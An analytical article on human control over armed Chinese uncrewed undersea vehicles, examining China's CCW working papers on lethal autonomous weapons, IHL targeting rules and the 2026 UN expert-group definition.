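# Human control over armed Chinese uncrewed undersea vehicles and China's stated position on lethal autonomous weapons

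## Armed undersea vehicles, the UN weapons talks and the idea of human control

An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with no crew aboard. Small ones survey the seabed and look for mines. China and several other countries are now building much larger ones, and some of the Chinese vehicles appear to carry weapons. China maintains in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that such weapons must stay under human control. A submerged vehicle can be out of contact with its base for hours or days, so whether China can keep to that position depends a good deal on what counts as human control.

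The largest of these craft are extra-large UUVs, or XLUUVs. The US Navy uses the term for UUVs more than 84 inches (about 2.1 metres) in diameter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024). These vehicles, roughly the size of a subway car, are too wide for the launch tubes of crewed American submarines, so they launch from a pier. Other navies may also launch them from a ship or by crane. The word "uncrewed" doesn't specify who controls the weapons. People can operate such vehicles remotely, semi-autonomously or, as the technology improves, autonomously. Navigation and weapons can also have different levels of autonomy, so a vehicle might navigate alone for a week but still need an officer's order to fire.

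Suppose a navy at war sends an XLUUV with two torpedoes to patrol the approaches to a strait. Before it leaves the pier, a commander authorizes it to attack enemy frigates inside a marked area for ten days. On the third day, while the vehicle is deep and out of contact, its sonar picks up a ship. Software compares the sound with a library of recorded signatures and finds a close enough match with an enemy frigate. It then checks that the ship is inside the area and releases a torpedo, without anyone ashore knowing the ship was there.

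Who decided to attack the ship, and when? The commander gave permission three days earlier and had never heard of this particular ship. The officers who approved the signature library did so perhaps months before, for a type of ship. Only the software had information about this ship, but it was applying conditions that people had written. Because the laws of war place their duties on people, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack as always a human one. That answers who decided, but leaves open how much the person had to know at the time. The paper concedes that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

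### The steps of an attack

An attack of this sort has four steps: detect, classify, decide and fire. Military doctrine divides the process further. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes NATO's version in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). For targets that appear during an operation, the sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. For targets known in advance, staff officers list candidates, check the intelligence on each, assess whether it is a lawful target and rank those that pass. The unit that will fire must then confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list.

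For the vehicle in the strait, detection means picking out a ship's noise from the noise of the sea, and classification means matching that noise to a type of ship. Machines can do both, but that alone does not make a weapon autonomous in the sense that worries governments. Most of the dispute concerns the next step, the decision to attack. Firing then follows mechanically from the earlier steps.

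"Decide" can mean choosing a category of target, such as enemy frigates in a given area, or picking out an actual member of that category. In the strait, the commander chose the category and the software picked out the target. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, similarly describes sensors, classifying algorithms and actuators carrying out a human decision to attack, with no human evaluating the sensor data before the weapon applies force.

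Under the US Defense Department's directive, which Sari quotes, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. The same XLUUV could therefore be either, depending on its orders. It is semi-autonomous if the commander sends it after one frigate that a patrol aircraft is tracking, and autonomous if its targets are whatever frigates come through the strait, although the phrase "specific groups" leaves some room for argument about the second case.

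Sari concludes that people can in principle delegate any of the four steps in the targeting process to a machine, though no existing system automates the whole process. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general laws of war apply. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks within an attack, but holds that humans must judge whether the attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military target at all.

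### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control commonly use three phrases. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular attack. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon can select and engage a target by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when, once the weapon is activated, nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

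| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Machine proposes, human checks | Machine, with a human watching | Machine |
| Decide | Human approves this attack | Machine proceeds unless a human objects | Machine applies conditions set earlier |
| Fire | Weapon fires on a human order | Weapon fires unless a human cancels | Weapon fires |

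The Phalanx gun, which warships have carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, is a familiar example of a weapon with a human on the loop. It searches, tracks, fires and checks the result without input from its operator, who can still intervene. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, with mines as the important exception. In an earlier working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2019) called such supervision, together with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, an absolute minimum, and said the design must give the operator enough time to act.

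These phrases suit a gun mounted on a ship better than a vehicle that dives. When an XLUUV has its mast above the surface, an officer ashore may be in the loop. An hour later on the same mission, the vehicle can be too deep for ordinary radio to reach, and then nobody is in the loop or on it. Classifying the weapon by these terms therefore requires specifying the point in the voyage.

People control an armed undersea vehicle before launch by deciding which targets it may attack, where and for how long, and how certain the target classification must be, and by testing whether the software stays within those limits. During the mission, they have control only through whatever they can still do, which may include receiving a report, correcting the target list, and approving an attack or calling one off.

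Governments have left room for both. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons concluded in 2019 that humans can exercise responsibility in various ways across a weapon's life cycle and through their interaction with it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control", common in the debate, does not settle the matter either. Gerald Mako, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), explains it as requiring humans to keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over critical functions, above all the choice and engagement of targets, but that definition leaves open how much is sufficient.

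There is a reasonable case for relying on control before launch, since a mission against enemy submarines in a small area with no other submarines may be more predictable than one in which a tired operator approves contacts on poor data. But limits set before launch cover only what the planners foresaw. If a ceasefire begins on the second day, or a neutral navy sends a ship similar to the target through the strait, someone must be able to reach the vehicle, or it must already have a rule that happens to cover the case. The ICRC asks for limits on targets, duration, scale and area, and also for effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. The vehicle in the strait could meet the requirement for limits but would fail the one for supervision while it was out of contact.

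### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), the legal name for the laws of war, requires a commander to test any such attack against three rules.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule is easiest to apply to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is less likely to trigger. The rule is much harder to apply to a car ferry that the enemy has requisitioned to carry troops. The ferry is a lawful target while it carries them and a civilian ship again once it no longer does, but its propellers sound the same in either case. For this reason the ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

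Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the frigate in the strait is overtaking a crowded passenger ferry a few hundred metres away, it is still a lawful target, but the attacker must weigh the passengers' lives against the value of sinking it. Foreseeable indirect harm counts too, such as fuel from the wreck reaching a fishing coast. Both the expected harm and the military advantage change with time. The ferry is nearby for only ten minutes. The frigate may be leading an invasion force on Monday and returning damaged from a failed invasion on Thursday, when sinking it gains far less. A planner can usefully study ferry timetables and exclude the ferry lane, but cannot know three days ahead what will be near the target.

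Precautions are the practical steps that people who plan or decide on an attack must take to avoid harming civilians. The main one here is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty to which China is a party. Sari notes that the duty is also customary law, which matters at sea because the Protocol's articles on attacks are mainly about civilians on land. A submarine captain with a doubtful contact can listen for longer, come up to use the periscope or ask headquarters about merchant traffic. The planners of an uncrewed mission can program some of these checks in advance, for example by making the vehicle follow a contact for an hour and hold fire if a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. They cannot program in the captain's option of asking someone, unless the vehicle breaks off to communicate.

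### When the attack begins

The three rules apply to "attacks", so it matters when an attack starts. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but argues that an attack starts when a human activates the weapon, after which it needs no further human input to select and engage a target. One reason is that humans must make the legal assessment, and with an autonomous weapon they can only make it before activation. Another is that existing treaty rules on mines impose several attack-related duties from the moment someone lays the mine. On this view, the commander in the strait decided on the attack three days before the vehicle fired its torpedo, and had to be satisfied then that every strike the vehicle might make, anywhere in its area during the ten days, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints.

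Sari disagrees, and divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual object about to be hit. The duty to verify applies to that specific object, so nobody can fully meet it at activation. At the pier, the commander could establish that enemy frigates are lawful targets and that the signature library is reliable, but could not verify this particular ship because no one had found it yet.

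Sari's argument seems stronger on this point. The ICRC's first reason shows that a human can make an assessment only before activation, not that this assessment is enough. But Sari's reading is no easier for a navy, because if part of the duty must be carried out at sea while no human is in contact, that part goes undone unless the machine does it.

Activation could also happen after the vehicle leaves the pier. The vehicle could sail with its torpedoes locked and receive permission to use them on the second day, during a communication window. This is a planned time when it comes up to send and receive messages. By the ICRC's account, the attack would then start on the second day, and the commander would have more recent information than at departure.

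### The Convention and its expert group

Governments debate these matters mainly under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes it as a framework treaty with five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose a further protocol, which could add a rule on autonomous weapons. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including China. After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, and it has met since 2017. It discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly those that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, though states dispute the exact wording. States outside the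 treaty, international organizations and campaign groups may also attend.

Both the Convention and the group work by consensus, so in practice every state has a veto over procedure as well as substance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from a group that monitors disarmament meetings, lists some of the procedural methods, such as refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers and insisting that a meeting be informal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the group's next mandate, and the text became "elaborate". The consensus rule favours states that are content with the present law, but it also means that the major military powers in the room have at least acquiesced to any wording that is adopted.

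Mako writes that China regards the CCW as the right place for these talks and has set out its views on autonomous weapons mostly in statements to the expert group. In them, China says states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

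## What China calls unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives the fullest account of the two categories. The Chinese delegation submitted it to the expert group that August as CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6. Three of its fifteen paragraphs contain nearly everything that matters for the definition. A working paper tells other delegations what a government would like to see, and it binds nobody, including that government. But Mako writes in his Lieber Institute article that China's test for banned weapons did not change through the group's 2025 sessions.

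### Which weapons the definition covers

China wants the talks to cover only "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", arguing that the Convention was never meant to ban all conventional weapons. For these platforms, China holds that autonomy matters only if the machine uses it in the "killing chain", which it lists as observation, orientation, decision and action. These roughly match detecting, classifying, deciding and firing. On this view, autonomous navigation alone raises no humanitarian concern.

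China's example of autonomy outside the killing chain is a drone that collects intelligence. This doesn't quite fit the list, because observation is the first link in the chain. The example works if the drone's pictures go to an archive, but if they go straight to a missile battery that fires two minutes later, the drone has carried out the observation step of an attack.

China also asks the expert group to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, and weapons against equipment from weapons against people. Neither of China's two tests uses these distinctions, so the same conditions apply to a gun that defends a ship and a drone that hunts infantry.

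### The five characteristics

The first criterion is lethality, which China defines as "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". The paper gives no threshold for "sufficient", though a heavy torpedo would presumably meet any plausible one. The criterion mainly separates weapons from other machines, so a vehicle that only jams sonar or cuts seabed cables falls outside the definition, even if no one supervises it.

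China defines autonomy as "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". It does not specify where that process starts and ends, and whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on this. An officer might load a target list into a drone, launch it and have no further contact with it before it strikes. If the task began when the officer wrote the list, a person did intervene, so the drone isn't autonomous. On that reading no weapon could be, since someone always has to give the machine its task. If the task began at launch, the drone is autonomous, but a similar drone that took one radio instruction halfway is not, even if it picked its target an hour later with nobody watching. If the task is only the attack itself, from detection to firing, both drones are autonomous. This last reading is closest to the usual description of autonomous weapons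 in the UN talks, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "entire process".

The wording also describes what people do during a mission, which a weapon's design only partly determines. The same drone could count as autonomous on a mission where its operators leave it alone, but not on one where they steer it. The English text requires only that nobody intervenes or has control, whatever the reason. Mako's summary in the Lieber Institute article is stricter. He describes the characteristic as full autonomy with no intervention possible, which would make it almost the same as the next item on China's list.

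The next characteristic is "impossibility for termination", which means that once the weapon has started, people have "no way to terminate the operation". This condition is absolute, so a weapon that its crew can call off only during the first ten minutes of a ten-hour flight does not meet it. The wording also does not require that a human end the operation. A timer that shuts the weapon down after six hours is arguably a way to terminate the operation, although nobody could use it to stop an attack in the second hour. A designer could therefore easily remove this characteristic from almost any weapon.

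As China uses the term, a weapon kills indiscriminately if it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Such a weapon would attack a hospital, a fishing boat or its own side's troops as readily as an enemy tank. A weapon with any working target filter falls outside this category, even if the filter often makes mistakes, because the weapon no longer attacks regardless of target. It is hard to think of a lawful use for an indiscriminate weapon, since it breaks the rule of distinction by design, or to see why an army would want one.

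The last characteristic, evolution, covers a device that learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". This describes learning in the field, so it excludes software that engineers trained on recorded data, tested and then froze before the mission. Frozen software can still behave unpredictably. For example, a sonar classifier may make errors in water with unfamiliar temperature layers, and it will repeat them on every voyage until someone retrains it. The definition doesn't cover this kind of unpredictability, which is probably more common in existing weapons. "Human expectations" is also vague, because the engineers who built the device, the officer who launched it and the government that bought it may all have expected different things.

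China acknowledges part of the problem. In the paragraph after the list, it encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, but not for termination or indiscriminate killing.

### All five at once

In paragraph 12 of the paper, China writes that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" clearly have "anti-human characteristics", and that the international community could consider a legal instrument to prohibit them. The proposed ban would not cover a weapon with only four of the five. For example, it would not cover a machine that kills at random and that nobody controls or can stop, if its software did not learn.

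In the preceding paragraph, China says that the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" the five, which could make the category wider or narrower. If the five are only examples, states could later declare a weapon unacceptable for some other reason, such as being designed to hunt people. If a weapon must have every characteristic to be unacceptable, adding more would shrink the ban further. The grammar slightly favours the narrower reading, because these are the characteristics that an unacceptable weapon "should" have. Paragraph 12 does not settle the question, because it addresses only weapons with all five.

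A delegation that wanted a wider ban could use the phrase to argue for one, since China has in effect said that its list is unfinished. So far, however, China has proposed banning only weapons that meet all five conditions, and Mako reads the paper the same way.

### The test for acceptable weapons

Under paragraph 13, acceptable weapons "could have a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". China says this means that people can use the weapons in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend them at any time, and that any military use of them follows the main rules of the laws of war, including the three on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

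The explanation does not require a human to approve each attack. A weapon could find, choose and strike its own targets and still be "always under human control", as long as it worked reliably and lawfully and someone could stop it at any time. This corresponds to having a human on the loop. Mako's Lieber Institute article also concludes that China's position is closer to supervision than to approval of every targeting decision.

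The suspension condition is nevertheless demanding. "At any time" rules out any period without contact, and "by human beings" rules out a timer, which might have satisfied the termination clause. To stop an attack, the operator also has to know that there is something to stop, and the order has to arrive before the weapon strikes. The paper addresses neither point. An operator who can switch off a drone at any second, but sees only a dot on a map and no picture of the target, would seem to meet the condition as written.

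The requirement to comply with the laws of war is also difficult to apply, because compliance depends on how and where people use a weapon. A drone that attacks anything with a tank's heat signature might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful beside a road full of buses and lorries. Strictly speaking, then, a weapon is "acceptable" only in a particular use, and a government could not certify it as acceptable when it leaves the factory.

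### Weapons that fail both tests

Written as conditions, the two tests look like this:

Unacceptable = lethal AND without human intervention or control for the whole task AND impossible to terminate AND indiscriminate AND evolving.

China calls an autonomous weapon acceptable only if it is secure, credible, reliable and manageable in use, humans can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

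A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features and acceptable only if it meets all three conditions, so it can easily fall into neither category. For example, suppose a drone searches for enemy radars and flies beyond radio range for twenty minutes. China would not ban it, because it attacks only radars, its software doesn't change in flight, and its crew can recall it before and after the gap. But it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it during those twenty minutes. A submerged vehicle has the same problem for hours or days.

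| Hypothetical weapon | All five characteristics? | Passes the acceptable test? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun that an operator can stop throughout | No | Yes, if reliable and lawful in use | Acceptable |
| Radar-hunting drone, out of contact for twenty minutes | No | No, nobody can suspend it during the gap | Neither |
| Closely supervised drone that cannot tell ambulances from army lorries | No | No, it cannot comply with distinction | Neither |
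| Drone that attacks everything, ignores all orders and keeps learning new ways to attack | Yes | No | Unacceptable |

The gap between the two categories is very large on paper. A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which gives sixteen combinations, and the ban covers only the one with all four. A weapon also fails the acceptable test if it has any one of autonomy, impossibility of termination or indiscriminate killing, because it is then outside human control, cannot be suspended or violates the principle of distinction. Only two combinations have none of these three characteristics, one with evolution and one without, so thirteen fall in neither category. Real weapons are not spread evenly over the sixteen, and some of the thirteen are strange, such as a weapon that a person steers but cannot stop. But weapons that are out of contact for part of a mission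 are quite ordinary, and they can fall into the gap even when they have none of the three characteristics in full.

China tells states to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, but offers no rule for weapons that fit neither category. One way to fill this gap is to treat the test for acceptable weapons as binding, so that states may not use any weapon that fails it. This would make China's position strict and rule out the radar-hunting drone. Another way is to treat every weapon outside the ban as acceptable, which would make "at any time" a goal rather than a requirement.

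China's general statements fit the strict reading better, because they call for all relevant weapons to be under human control. Its treaty proposal fits the loose reading, because it would prohibit only weapons with all five characteristics. For other weapons, countries would "decide on their own specific measures" according to their national situation, under paragraph 14. A Chinese commander who sent a weapon out of contact would therefore be going against his government's stated policy, but not against any treaty it has proposed.

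### China's reasons for a narrow ban

Before giving its definition, China argues that a weapon that is autonomous at some stages of the kill chain does not necessarily have indiscriminate effects, so a general ban could weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and even their right to use the technology peacefully. The argument has some merit, because a treaty that banned every weapon able to select and engage targets by itself would also ban the Phalanx gun, which has to react faster than a person can.

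China's reasons for wanting autonomy can also conflict with its test for acceptable weapons. China says autonomy is meant to reduce dependence on "human and external resources" and to help weapons adapt to complex surroundings and survive. A radio link to an operator is an external resource that an enemy will try to jam or locate in a war. Autonomy is most useful to a military when that link is lost, which is also when people can no longer suspend the weapon. The paper recommends both reducing dependence on such resources and keeping the ability to suspend the weapon, but it does not discuss what a commander should do when the two conflict.

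For acceptable weapons, China prefers "tiered and categorized regulation", which would presumably put heavier duties on riskier weapons, though China doesn't describe the tiers. It recommends restraint in research and development, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle, thorough training for those who develop and use it, and international ethical norms. It also suggests that states compare practices through case studies and scenario workshops. These general measures are sensible, but a state could adopt them all and still field almost any weapon it wanted.

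In the Lieber Institute article, Mako criticizes the line as "remarkably narrow". He says it leaves out a wide range of new autonomous capabilities, many of which China is developing, and that some of these could still fail to tell civilians from combatants or to judge proportionality in cluttered surroundings. He also argues that, although commanders must answer for unlawful attacks, it is much harder to say who is accountable when a weapon has substantial autonomy and human involvement is only loosely defined. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review new weapons for legality, but Mako says it reveals very little about those reviews. Other major powers are similarly secretive.

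The laws of war apply to every weapon outside China's proposed ban, so the ban's narrowness does no legal harm, but the ban would also do very little good. Those laws already prohibit weapons that kill regardless of their target, which includes every weapon in China's unacceptable category. The proposed treaty would mostly confirm that prohibition, and only for the subset of such weapons that also learn and cannot be stopped. Mako therefore seems right about the ban. His criticism is less convincing as a verdict on China's whole position, because its conditions for acceptable weapons are demanding. The weakness of those conditions is that each government would apply them to itself.

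### Changes since 2016

Six years earlier, China was more pessimistic about these weapons. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), presented at the Convention's Fifth Review Conference, China doubted that such a weapon could make distinctions and said it was "incapable of proportionate decisions". China also warned that autonomous weapons would lower the cost of war and make wars more frequent, and asked states to be cautious in using them until there was a solution.

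Under the 2022 paper, an acceptable weapon must comply with proportionality. If China still believes that machines cannot make proportionate decisions, a human would have to judge proportionality, either at the time of the attack or beforehand for every attack the weapon might carry out. The paper neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier claim that machines are incapable of such decisions.

China's position on national reviews changed more clearly. In 2016 it argued for a protocol on the grounds that states' own reviews of new weapons could not deal with the concerns, because the reviews differ from country to country and their results are not binding. By 2022 it was recommending that countries choose their own measures for all acceptable weapons, which is open to the same objection. China had also issued a position paper on military AI in December 2021, which it describes in the 2022 text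 as making proposals on AI security governance.

The 2016 and 2022 papers both cite the Convention's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a model for a treaty. That 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or manufacture. It also allows rangefinders and other military lasers. The precedent therefore suits a government that wants a narrow ban and wants to continue its research. In 2016 China referred specifically to a protocol on "the use of" autonomous weapons. The 2022 wording, a legal instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", could extend to development, but in the same paper China asks only for self-restraint in research and development.

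China has also consistently insisted that states agree on a definition of these weapons before they negotiate a treaty. The 2016 paper calls definition and scope the precondition for discussing anything else, and the 2022 paper calls the definition the key to negotiating any practical measures. This is reasonable, because states can hardly ban something they can't identify. But it can also delay a treaty for a long time, because any one state in the group, including China, can block a definition.

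### "Human control" and "meaningful human control"

In 2016 China named "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" as examples of vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. Its 2022 paper uses the term "human control" but never "meaningful human control", and its official statements in the following years also omit "meaningful". Yet Mako writes in the Lieber Institute article that China has consistently required autonomous weapons to stay under "Meaningful Human Control". Mako also puts "appropriate" human involvement in quotation marks as a Chinese phrase, but the 2022 paper doesn't contain it and instead refers to "necessary human-machine interaction". Mako may simply be using the debate's standard vocabulary to describe the Chinese view, but a reader could easily think that China has accepted a concept it had criticized.

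China's omission of "meaningful" matters in practice because people who use the word want to exclude control that exists only formally, such as an operator who has two seconds to object to a strike and no information about the target. "Human control" alone might include that operator. China does say "always", which sets a strict requirement for how long control must last, but its phrase barely addresses the quality of that control. China was right in 2016 that "meaningful" is vague, but it has not supplied the strict definition it asked for, and paragraph 13 is the closest it has come.

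A government white paper suggests that Chinese officials may have in mind control through orders given in advance. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". An unauthorized action is one that the chain of command did not permit. If a commander permits an attack before a mission starts, an attack within the terms of that permission is authorized, even if nobody could have stopped it. This is one phrase in a long document and may not carry much weight, but it fits control through advance orders much better than "suspended by human beings at any time" does.

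### Statements and votes since 2024

China says it supports negotiating a treaty, but only once conditions allow. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024), addressed to the First Committee, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, calls it necessary to negotiate a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) likewise supports negotiations "when the conditions are mature" and says that states should first seek consensus on working characterizations and on the scope of regulation. It also calls for restraint in developing AI weapons, but again not for a ban on developing them.

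The ministry published that second statement on 29 October 2025. On 6 November the First Committee voted on a resolution urging the expert group to complete its draft elements of an instrument. According to Mako in the Lieber Institute article, 156 states voted in favour, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The abstention is consistent with wanting a treaty later, but less consistent with China's strong language about the dangers of these weapons.

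Later that month China sent the Convention's members a short paper, *Working paper* (2025), which supports a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and encourages the expert group to continue its discussions and make substantive progress as soon as possible. It mentions neither a binding instrument on autonomous weapons nor the two categories. That doesn't show that China had dropped them, since the paper covers the Convention's work in general and much of it is about clearing landmines.

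The strongest recent language came from Defense Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin, who said on 11 March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). He objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Taken literally, his statement goes further than the 2022 paper, under which an acceptable weapon may choose its own targets as long as someone can stop it. But Jiang was answering a question about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of AI and its use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He was mainly criticizing the United States, and he did not say what his statement would mean for any Chinese weapon.

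China did not block the expert group's final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a UN preparatory meeting. On 29 October the First Committee voted again, on a resolution calling on the Convention's members to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, gives the result as 163 in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China therefore voted in favour, abstained again or did not vote.

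The Review Conference in November 2026 then gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The parties will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after the drafting is finished, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). JURIST and the activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to major military powers, and name the United States and Russia. China could have vetoed the outcome, as any party could, but did not.

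The order of work, with substance first and legal form later, suits China's stated position quite well, but the content of the mandate suits it less. Løvold reports that one version of the text in the final hours referred to an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words as well as to "negotiate", and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. China's scheme needs a prohibition on unacceptable weapons and regulation of acceptable ones, and the new mandate does not commit the group to either.

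## How the 2026 UN text and other definitions differ from China's

On 4 September 2026 the UN's expert group adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons that is much wider than China's category of unacceptable ones. It covers weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves, whether or not they learn, kill indiscriminately or keep operating after an order to stop. But the group's report does not ban a weapon just for fitting this description, and its requirements for people who use such weapons seem looser in some ways than China's test for acceptable weapons.

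### Paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari quotes the adopted wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, and thinks the definition leaves important questions open.

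The definition depends mostly on the word "capable". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told delegates shortly before the adoption that this word governs everything after it in the sentence. What a weapon was designed for and its primary function do not matter. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them, according to a United Nations transcript.

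The UN makes these transcripts with speech-recognition software and warns that they are not official records. They contain obvious mistakes, and one from the following week spells the chair's surname several ways. His exact words are therefore uncertain, but his meaning is clear enough on the points that matter here.

Under China's wording, the same drone could count as autonomous on one mission and not on the next, depending on whether its operators intervened. Paragraph 25 avoids this problem. An extra-large undersea vehicle with software that can pick out a ship and torpedo it falls under the paragraph even on a voyage where an officer approves every shot. The drawback is that another government can photograph a vehicle at a pier and measure its hull, but it cannot see whether the software can choose a target. An update could also quickly add or remove that ability.

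The reference to death is a late addition that does not appear in the opening sentence of the June 2026 draft, as quoted in Sari's working paper. The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", brings the UN text closer to China's criterion of lethality. But "capable" also applies to this phrase, so a weapon need not kill anyone on a given mission to qualify. A vehicle with a torpedo that could sink a crewed frigate would count even if its orders were to destroy an unmanned buoy. A vehicle that could only jam sonar would presumably fall outside both definitions.

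Sari mainly criticizes the words "operating together". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which limited the description to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new words meant the same and avoided a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because sensors and computers in a network can work together quite loosely, and the one that finds the target may change from one attack to the next.

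Suppose, for example, that hydrophones on the seabed pass a submarine's position to an armed vehicle that then pursues it. China's definition covers only platforms with a lethal payload, so it would exclude the hydrophones, which carry no explosive. Under paragraph 25, they might be part of the weapon simply because they can help find its targets. Sari points out in an EJIL: Talk! post that the parties to Additional Protocol I might then have to review such equipment as they review new weapons, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

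### A class of targets and a specific group

Under paragraph 25, a weapon is still a lethal autonomous weapon if a commander approves only a category of targets in advance and the machine determines which objects in it to attack. When delegations asked about "specific group of targets" in one of the sub-paragraphs, In den Bosch put on record that it means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. By implication, the paragraph does not cover an attack on such a group in the same way.

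If a patrol aircraft finds three enemy frigates sailing together and staff officers send a vehicle to attack those three, the officers have chosen a specific group. If they instead order the vehicle to wait in a strait and attack any frigate of that type, they have approved a class of targets. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves the second case open to argument, but the chair's explanation leaves little room for it.

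The vehicle that hunts the three frigates may carry the same software as the one that waits in the strait. If only capability matters, it is a lethal autonomous weapon on both missions, but if the officers' choice of a specific group takes it outside the paragraph, its status again depends on its orders. The chair asked delegations to read the sentences together and consistently, but did not explain how to treat a weapon that can perform both tasks. The more natural reading is that the exception applies only to weapons that cannot choose within a class, since otherwise the word "capable" would matter much less. On that reading, a vehicle with a library of ship signatures and the software to act on it would always count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

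The chair's explanation is not part of the paragraph, so a government could later say it never agreed to that explanation. Turkey told the same meeting that paragraph 25 is descriptive and, as sub-paragraph (c) states, does not prejudge future understandings. But the states that joined the consensus that night had already heard the explanation, which makes it harder for them to claim that a class of targets was always meant to be an exception.

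### What the report asks of people

In den Bosch summarized the adopted text at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript. The text requires states to exercise control and human judgment to ensure that they comply with the law of armed conflict, and it specifies how they do this. It includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. Other provisions cover responsibility and accountability. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law.

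These accounts contain no sign that a human must approve each attack, or of anything like China's condition that people can suspend the weapon "at any time". The chair's summary also doesn't contain the word "meaningful", which China criticized in 2016.

In an undersea mission, a commander can exercise judgment about an attack without keeping control of the vehicle. At the pier, the commander can judge that frigates in a strait are lawful targets and that few civilian ships pass there in winter. Three days later, the commander may have no control over the vehicle beyond the limits already in its software, because it spends most of its mission out of contact. In one debate on the draft, Singapore welcomed Irish efforts to address the link between control and judgment "as exercised by a human", according to a UN transcript.

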